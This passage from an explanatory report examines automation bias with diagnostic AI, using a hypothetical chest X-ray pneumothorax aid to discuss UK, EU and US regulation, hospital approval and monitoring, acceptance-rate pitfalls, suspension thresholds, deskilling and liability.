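The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK, including diagnostic AI. Great Britain's device law comes from older EU directives and also requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use error. Northern Ireland follows the MDR. The MHRA's *Regulation of AI in healthcare* explains that the agency is still considering what the rules for AI devices should be.

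In September 2025 it set up an independent commission to advise on them. The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such a call tend to have strong views, so the result should not be read as a survey of NHS staff.

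The commission published its recommendations on September 10, 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the main ones:

- The MHRA should authorise new AI models in stages, starting with close supervision and tight limits, much as learner drivers have to show L-plates.
- Manufacturers and regulators should monitor devices throughout their working life.
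- The public should be able to look up safety information about a device, including incidents.
- The MHRA should have stronger powers of enforcement.

None of this is law yet. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) says that a cross-government response will follow.

Staged authorisation could produce the missing evidence, because a few supervised sites could record what doctors decided before and after they saw the software's output. The results could also mislead, because doctors may behave differently once supervision ends. Monitoring that tracks only the software's accuracy will not show whether doctors have stopped reading films the software has not marked.

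The commission also found that the public supports AI in healthcare only under certain conditions, including meaningful human oversight. Patients therefore rely on human oversight, which automation bias weakens.

### One chest X-ray aid under both systems

Suppose the manufacturer sells the X-ray aid to a hospital in Germany and another in England. The table shows where each organisation should deal with the risk that a resident accepts an unmarked film as normal.

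| Organisation | Document | What it should contain | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, under the MDR | Risk management file, usability file and clinical evaluation | The scenario, the design changes that reduce the risk, and tests with users | The manufacturer's representative signs a declaration that the device meets the law, and the notified body issues a certificate. |
| German hospital, under Article 26 from August 2028 | None specified. A written record of who oversees the tool would be sensible. | Names, training, authority and support | Article 26 requires no signature. |
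| Manufacturer, under DCB0129 | Hazard log and safety case | The same scenario, with the controls that the manufacturer expects the hospital to supply | The manufacturer's clinical safety officer normally approves the safety case. |
| English hospital, under DCB0160 | Hazard log and safety case | The scenario as it would happen on this hospital's night shift, with local evidence | The hospital's clinical safety officer normally approves the safety case, and senior managers authorise use. |

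None of the rules now in force for the X-ray aid refers to automation bias by name, so a team that does not recognise the hazard could complete every required document without mentioning it.

The English hospital has the clearest duty to think about its own staff. Its hazard log already has an entry for a pneumothorax that a doctor overlooks on an unmarked film. In its safety case, the hospital has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It might first claim that trained residents can safely use the tool on upright films of adults. It would then support this with a narrower claim, that residents detect at least 60% of the pneumothoraces the software misses, and cite the reader study as evidence.

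Suppose the study finds that residents detect only 50% of the pneumothoraces that the software misses. Of the 20 it misses in 13 months, they would overlook ten instead of eight. Under the log's other assumptions, that would mean one serious injury about every 18 months. This rate falls between the hospital's ratings for "about once a year" and "once every two to five years", so the safety officer can't just look up a score. The hospital has to add a control, restrict the tool or explain in the signed safety case why the benefit to other patients justifies the risk.

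The signed argument gives a later investigator a record of what the hospital believed about its doctors and why, but it doesn't prove that the tool is safe. The officer may be a colleague of the people who want the tool, and a well-written argument can rest on a small study.

### Whether a duty of awareness is enough

One objection to Article 14 is that someone may know about automation bias and still give in to it. The experiments described earlier support this objection, since Skitka's students often followed an automated aid that they knew could be wrong.

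The duty is also hard to enforce, as *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out. A manufacturer could put a warning in the instructions and give users a short quiz. All the residents might pass the quiz and still report half of the images as normal when the AI misses a pneumothorax. Warnings also come last in the MDR's order of priority for risk controls.

Defenders of the law can reply that Article 14 requires more than awareness, because people must also be able to oversee the system effectively. More importantly, the MDR already lets authorities ask for evidence of what users do. If doctors could cause serious harm by relying too much on the absence of a mark on a film, the usability file should include that scenario, and the summative evaluation should include films that the software got wrong. If the manufacturer claims that the tool helps doctors diagnose, the clinical evaluation should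 include doctors' results with the tool. A notified body can question a file that contains neither the usability evidence nor the doctors' results.

The reply correctly describes what authorities can demand, but manufacturers can offer less. IEC 62366-1 sets no minimum number of participants and no pass mark. Suppose 15 doctors each see one film with a pneumothorax that the software missed, and five of them call it normal. This would show that the problem exists, but the 95% confidence interval for its frequency would run from about 15% to 58%. The manufacturer could then add a warning and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. In the clinical evaluation, it may be able to use data from an equivalent device, or justify relying on technical tests instead of clinical data.

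The European Commission could close some of this gap. The Omnibus requires it to publish guidelines by August 1, 2027, on how the AI Act's risk management fits with the product laws. Those guidelines could call for tests that include wrong outputs wherever human review is one of the controls. Without such guidance, two products could meet the same rules with very different evidence about their users.

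Hospitals will usually have to ask for that evidence, because the MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, and most diagnostic software is in a lower class. A hospital can make the purchase conditional on seeing the summative evaluation and any reader study, including how many wrong outputs the participants saw and how many they accepted.

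## Hospital approval, first use and monitoring

Even with the manufacturer's test results, a hospital still has to decide whether its own staff can use the tool safely. It also has to keep reviewing that decision once the tool is in use, because the software, staff and patients all change.

### The Joint Commission guidance

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the largest US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published guidance on the responsible use of AI. CHAI's members include health systems, patient advocates and technology companies. The guidance has seven elements: governance structures, patient privacy, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety problems, assessment of risk and bias, and education and training (Becker's Hospital Review, *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*).

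*New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen) counts three recommendations among the most important: a multidisciplinary committee, validation on local patient data and workflows before deployment, and continuous monitoring afterwards. Validation on local workflows matters most for automation bias, but a committee could interpret it as testing clinicians with the tool or as just checking that the output reaches the right screen. Either interpretation is possible because CHAI (2025) calls the recommendations high-level and lets each organisation interpret them flexibly.

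The Joint Commission has released a voluntary certification for hospitals that can show they have the governance, safeguards, monitoring and education to use AI responsibly, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The certification is evidence about how a hospital is run, but it doesn't measure how often the hospital's doctors follow a particular tool when it is wrong.

### How many hospitals test their tools

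The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a US federal agency, analysed a 2024 national hospital survey. Among hospitals using predictive AI, which includes risk scores and treatment recommendations, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, 74% had done so for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some after installation. Fewer had evaluated all or most of their models (71% for accuracy and 57% for bias). About half of the invited hospitals responded, and 15% of those using predictive AI did not know whether anyone had checked its accuracy.

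Healthcare Dive, citing a *Health Affairs* study of 2023 data, reported lower figures, with 61% of hospitals testing accuracy locally and 44% testing for bias. These are close to ONC's 2023 figures for hospitals that had tested all or most of their models, so most of the apparent rise from 61% to 82% comes from a different way of counting.

The survey's questions are a bigger limitation. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes three kinds of local evaluation in the survey: accuracy, bias and monitoring after installation. A hospital could truthfully report all three without having shown a clinician a wrong output.

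In a more recent but much smaller study, researchers interviewed 27 US healthcare leaders in May and June 2026, according to TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*. Of the organisations with tools from outside suppliers, 92% said they evaluated them, but only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated testing environment. Some leaders used "validation" to mean checking that a workflow functioned, while others used it to mean tracking accuracy, bias and safety over time.

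In the 2025 survey, 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images and 54% used it for clinical decision support (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*).

### Questions for the supplier

A 2024 US certification rule for health-record software, HTI-1, required developers of certified software to give hospitals a plain-language description of each decision support tool, known as "source attributes". According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the required details include the tool's output, its intended use, the uses outside its scope, and its training and test data.

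ONC is withdrawing these requirements. It published a new rule, HTI-5, on October 28, 2026, which takes effect on December 28. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that the rule removes the source attributes and developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Developers will also no longer have to test the finished software with users and report the results, and will only have to attest to safety-enhanced design.

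TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements. Hospitals and clinicians also objected that the change would leave them to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC's reasons for the change included developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the model descriptions. That is a fair reason not to expect a doctor on a night shift to read them, but a purchasing committee has time to.

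The loss is smaller for a hospital buying the chest X-ray aid than for one buying a deterioration score. The rules cover developers of certified health IT, but 73% of the hospitals that used AI to interpret images in 2025 got it only from sources other than their health-record developer. The source attributes also described the software and its data, so a hospital would have had to ask separately how users behaved.

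Many of the capabilities that certification used to guarantee will now depend on contracts, as Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) points out. A hospital should therefore get the supplier's answers in writing before it signs. Besides who tested the product, which version they used and how many wrong outputs they followed, it should ask:

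- How busy were the participants, and how many of the cases with wrong outputs would they have got wrong unaided?
- What has changed since the version they tested?
- On which patients and images does the software fail most often?
- Will the hospital have a log of every output, with the software version and the time the user saw it?
- How much notice will the supplier give of an update, and can the hospital postpone it?

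Suppliers often respond to questions about users with a sensitivity and a specificity, which describe only the software.

### From local data to a signed decision

Each step in an approval should produce some evidence on over-reliance, and should be able to end the project.

| Step | Evidence on over-reliance | Reason to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Questions to the supplier | Users' responses to wrong outputs in the supplier's own tests | The supplier has no such results and will not help to produce them. |
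| 2. Validation on local data | A list of local cases the software got wrong, and how often unaided doctors also get them wrong | The software is too inaccurate for the decision it is meant to support. |
| 3. Committee review | Reader-study results for each user group, compared with pass marks set beforehand | A user group fails. |
| 4. Staff training | Each user's answers on cases this product got wrong | A user has not completed the exercise. |
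| 5. Limited first use | First readings, final decisions and later diagnoses | Staff work around the safeguards or use the tool on excluded patients. |
| 6. Written decision | All of the above, with the remaining doubts | The signatory cannot explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. |

Local validation usually produces an accuracy figure, which can be valuable in itself. Sánchez reports that the sepsis model described earlier had an area under the curve of only 0.63 (0.5 is no better than guessing) in an outside check. The individual errors are just as useful, because they become the test cases for the reader study and for training.

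The committee for the X-ray aid should include an emergency doctor, a radiologist, someone from IT, a patient-safety lead and one of the residents who will use the tool at night. It also needs one named person who can refuse approval and did not sponsor the purchase. English hospitals already have a clinical safety officer who could take this role. In ONC's survey, 74% of hospitals said more than one group or person was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Several reviewers may catch more problems, but each can also assume another has checked how clinicians respond to the tool.

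Attending training is weak evidence that a resident can catch the software's errors. The hospital could test each resident by mixing ten films that the software got wrong with films it got right, without saying which are which. A resident who accepts most of the errors needs supervised practice before working alone with the tool. Temporary doctors should take the same test or have no access to the software's output.

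Limited first use is the supervised pilot described earlier, in which a radiologist also reads every film. The hospital should remove this second reading in stages, starting with patients who are staying in hospital anyway.

The written decision should name the software version, the users, the patients and the conditions under which the approval ends. If the residents do well on films the software has marked but poorly on unmarked ones, the committee could restrict the approval by requiring the specialist to look at the unmarked film of any breathless patient before discharge. That condition is unrealistic if the specialist is usually busy in the resuscitation room, and the committee should then stop the deployment.

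### Why the acceptance rate is a poor safety measure

Once the tool is live, the easiest figure to collect is the acceptance rate, the share of all suggestions that users accept. It combines two kinds of behaviour that ought to be counted separately:

acceptance rate = (share of advice that is right × acceptance of right advice) + (share that is wrong × acceptance of wrong advice)

Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time. User A accepts 95% of its right advice and 30% of its wrong advice. User B accepts 90% of its right advice and 75% of its wrong advice.

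User A: 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 88.5%

User B: 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 88.5%

| Per 1,000 suggestions | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 855 | 810 |
| Right advice rejected | 45 | 90 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 30 | 75 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 70 | 25 |

If each case is a yes-or-no decision, rejecting wrong advice gives the correct answer. User A then makes 75 mistakes and user B makes 165, although a dashboard would show the two users as identical. User B would make only 100 mistakes by accepting all the advice.

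The acceptance rate can also mislead when the tool gets worse. If the tool's accuracy falls to 80% and both users respond as before, user A's rate drops to 82%, but user B's only to 87%. A manager might worry about user A, whose rate fell because they were catching more errors.

### Better measures

The hospital needs a later diagnosis to tell which advice was wrong. In the X-ray example, a radiologist reports every film in the morning, so the hospital can compare that report with the software's output and the resident's decision. A radiologist who has seen the output may repeat the software's mistake, so a second radiologist should read a sample of films without seeing the output. Later CT scans and return visits can reveal other misses, though mostly in patients who became ill enough to be examined again.

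Only about 20 of the 8,840 unmarked films in the example show a pneumothorax, so a random sample of 200 would probably contain none. The second radiologist's time is better used reviewing unmarked films from patients who came back within a week, had a later CT scan or went home with unexplained breathlessness, along with a small random sample to catch cases outside these groups.

Because the software rarely misses a finding, the hospital can use known misses to test whether residents still check its output. Every three months, each of 12 residents could read five films that the software had missed, mixed into a larger number of ordinary ones. If residents accepted the software's wrong reading on 30% of the missed films, and the correlation between answers from the same resident was 0.2, the 60 answers would give a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The test could therefore reveal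 a large, sudden drop in checking but not a slow decline. The hospital should run these tests in a separate training system, since an invented patient in the live queue could delay care for a real one.

The committee should split both kinds of results by grade, shift and time since training, because an average can hide a large problem among junior residents, as it did in the breast-imaging experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues. If the groups are small, the committee may have to combine several quarters of data to get meaningful figures.

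Access logs provide an earlier warning because they cover every film. They might show that one resident enters "normal" within two seconds of opening most films, or that doctors are viewing the output for portable films. Time on screen does not measure how carefully someone looked, so the resident's quick entries are a reason to talk to them but do not establish over-reliance.

### Updates, falling accuracy and outages

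Software can become less accurate when the supplier changes the model or when conditions at the hospital change, for example when it buys a new X-ray machine. Holly Wiberg, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, notes in TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026* that language-model systems are often revised, and she recommends automating regular checks. In the same article Ashish Atreja, president of an AI health company, says most organisations have no way to monitor models continuously. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but his remark is a reason not to assume that the 79% of hospitals that reported some evaluation or monitoring do it continuously.

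Before accepting an update, a hospital should run the old and new versions on the same stored films and compare the results film by film. Two versions could have the same sensitivity, each missing 20 of 200 pneumothoraces, but share only ten of those misses. Residents who had learned where the old version failed would be unprepared for the ten that only the new version misses. If the new version misses different kinds of films, or marks noticeably more or fewer films, the hospital should repeat part of the reader study.

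If the software stops working unnoticed and the display shows films without marks, a resident may take them all as normal. Besides showing the "not assessed" message suggested earlier, the hospital can send a stored film with an obvious pneumothorax through the system at the start of each shift, under a clearly labelled test record, and check that the mark appears.

The fallback plan has to cover medical staffing as well as the computers. If the department has reduced its staffing because the tool saves time, it will be short of people during an outage. Twice a year, it could hold a planned night without the tool, with extra staff on duty, to find out how long unaided reading takes.

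### Incident forms

A question such as "Did you rely too much on the AI?" will not reveal much, because clinicians may not know that it influenced them. The form should ask for facts that someone can check:

- What did the software show, and which version was running?
- Did the clinician record a judgement before seeing the output?
- What did they look at to verify it?
- How many patients were waiting, and who was available to give a second opinion?
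- Did anyone later in the patient's care base a decision on the same output?

Staff should answer these questions after every missed or wrong diagnosis in which the tool was available. If they answer them only when somebody suspects the software, the hospital will miss most omission errors.

The Joint Commission advises hospitals to add AI incidents to their existing safety systems and to send confidential reports, without patients' identities, to independent bodies, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026). Taylor (2026) reports in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* that ECRI, the patient-safety organisation, has expanded its reporting network to include AI-related risks. Pooling reports across hospitals could reveal a failure that each hospital sees only once.

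### When to suspend the tool

The hospital should set its suspension thresholds before the tool goes live. For the X-ray aid they might be:

| Trigger | Immediate action |
|---|---|
| The software fails the test film at the start of a shift. | Hide its output and use the fallback plan. |
| A patient suffers serious harm after a doctor followed a wrong output. | Stop using the output in discharge decisions until the committee has reviewed the case. |
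| In one quarter, the software leaves ten or more of about 46 pneumothoraces unmarked. | Suspend it and check for a change in the software, equipment or patients. |
| In one quarter, residents overlook five or more pneumothoraces on unmarked films. | Require a second reader for unmarked films. |
| In the quarterly test, residents call more than 55% of the software's misses normal. | Require a second reader and retrain the residents. |

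The 55% is halfway between the 40% that the hazard log assumes with its safeguards and the 70% it assumes without them.

The software's threshold of ten missed pneumothoraces out of 46 in a quarter works fairly well. The software will reach it in only about 1% of quarters if its sensitivity is still 90%, but in about 65% if sensitivity has fallen to 77%, the break-even point in the hazard analysis.

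The threshold for overlooked cases is much weaker. The hazard log's estimate is about two a quarter with the safeguards in place, and the count would reach the threshold of five by chance in roughly 4% of quarters. If residents stopped finding any of the pneumothoraces that the software missed, they would still overlook only four or five in an average quarter, so the count would reach the threshold only about half the time. A department can therefore lose this protection completely and see nothing unusual in its figures for months. This is the main reason for using known test cases as well as counting real misses.

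Suspending the tool also has risks. In the hazard analysis, the department detected more pneumothoraces with the tool than without it, even when residents relied on it heavily, so adding a second reader may be safer than switching it off. The senior doctor on duty should still be able to hide the output without waiting for a committee, and restarting the tool should require the same signature as the original approval.

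### Deskilling

Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability after regular use of a tool. The best-known clinical evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), in which Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps at the end of 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI.

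The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

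The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed over those months could have contributed. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including 734 with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and doctors with more patients may search less thoroughly. Detection with AI was 25.3%, also below the original unaided rate. That difference could be chance, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less effective both with and without AI.

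Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark a polyp, and searched less actively on days without it. The result is the same for a patient whose adenoma is missed, but a hospital might correct a habit with a reminder, whereas a lost skill would need practice. Sánchez classifies the finding as a "signal", meaning it comes from a single study or from a design open to other explanations.

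Even if deskilling caused the whole fall, that alone would not justify removing the tool. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the detection rate by 14.4 percentage points, from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a department gained 14.4 points with AI and lost 6 without it, its overall detection rate would rise if it used AI in more than about 29% of colonoscopies. The two studies involved different doctors and patients, so this estimate is rough, but it shows why deskilling matters most where a tool is often unavailable or often wrong.

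A hospital can tell whether its staff are losing skill only if it measures their unaided performance before introducing the tool. For the X-ray aid, the reader study provides that baseline. Repeating the unaided part each year, with new films of similar difficulty, would reveal any large decline. Residents who train with the tool from their first week have no earlier skill to lose, so the hospital should compare them with previous residents at the same stage of training.

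### Who is responsible when a clinician follows wrong advice

Traditionally, the clinician who makes a decision is responsible for it. Sánchez notes that with AI, accountability spreads across developers, the organisations that deploy the tool and the people who use it. Palmieri and colleagues say it is unclear in the United States who has to validate the models and who pays when things go wrong.

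There is a good argument for keeping clinicians responsible when they are able to check the AI's output. They can examine the patient, and a doctor who expects somebody else to take the blame has less reason to check. But suppose a resident with 12 patients waiting wrongly accepts a film that the AI left unmarked, and the hospital's own study had found that half of its trained residents make this mistake. It would be hard to show that this resident was unusually careless. The hospital chose the staffing and the display, and it knew the error rate.

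Responsibility should depend on what each party knew and could change. The supplier should be responsible for failing to disclose a weakness it knew about. The hospital should be responsible for approving the tool in conditions where its own evidence showed that clinicians did not catch the tool's errors. The clinician should be responsible for ignoring a warning that they had the time and skill to act on. Courts may divide liability differently, and the rules vary between jurisdictions.

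If a hospital tests whether its clinicians over-rely on the AI, an injured patient's lawyer could use the results against it. A hospital that never tests for this can claim that it didn't know. Regulators and accreditors could remove the advantage of not testing by making the test a standard expectation, so that failing to run it would count against the hospital.

Public reactions may also encourage clinicians to follow the tool. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. These mock jurors sided with the patient more often when AI had detected the abnormality than when AI had also missed it. A radiologist who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to accept the software's marks, even doubtful ones, and less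 reason to search where it has marked nothing. The participants read only a short description and were not a real jury, but radiologists may still change their behavior because they fear how a jury would judge them.

### What a small hospital can afford

A hospital with eight emergency doctors and no data scientists can reasonably object that it cannot do all this. In ONC's 2024 figures, 59% of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds used predictive AI, compared with 96% of the largest, and small hospitals were less likely than medium and large ones to report local tests. But after adjusting for other differences, Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals (very small ones, usually far from any other) were no less likely than others to adopt generative AI in 2025, so staff at hospitals that test less do not necessarily use fewer tools.

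CHAI promised playbooks that hospitals could use whatever their resources, based on workshops with hospitals of all sizes. Hospitals can also share the most expensive work. If eight doctors each read ten films on which the software missed a finding, the margin of error around a result of 30% would be about 17 percentage points. If five similar hospitals pooled their results, the margin would fall to between seven and eight points. They could share one set of films and one analyst, and each hospital would still see how its own doctors had done.

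Each hospital has to do some of the work itself, because another hospital's results cannot show whether the software works with the local X-ray machine or who is on duty overnight. A reasonable minimum would be a one-page description of the users, a check of the software on stored local films, a short reading exercise that includes known software errors, a fallback plan and one named person who can switch the tool off. An exercise with 40 films at a minute each would take eight doctors a little over five hours combined. That is enough to find out whether most of them accept the software's misses, but not to distinguish an acceptance rate of 20% from one of 40%.

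The hospital can make up for weaker evidence by limiting what the tool may influence. It could use the software to move suspicious films to the front of the radiologist's queue and forbid discharges based on an unmarked film. False marks would then mostly waste time. Other doctors who can see the output might still be reassured by an unmarked film, so the hospital should show the output only to the radiologist.

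This restriction also keeps the tool from the doctors who may need it most. A small hospital may have no radiologist at night, and its doctors may see few pneumothoraces in a year. If the tool would prevent many more misses than it caused, waiting for a perfect study would harm patients too. In that case the hospital could begin by joining a shared reader study and arranging for a radiologist elsewhere to read films before high-risk patients go home. If it can do neither, it has no good way to know whether its doctors would catch the tool's mistakes, and it should not let them send patients home because the tool marked nothing on the film.
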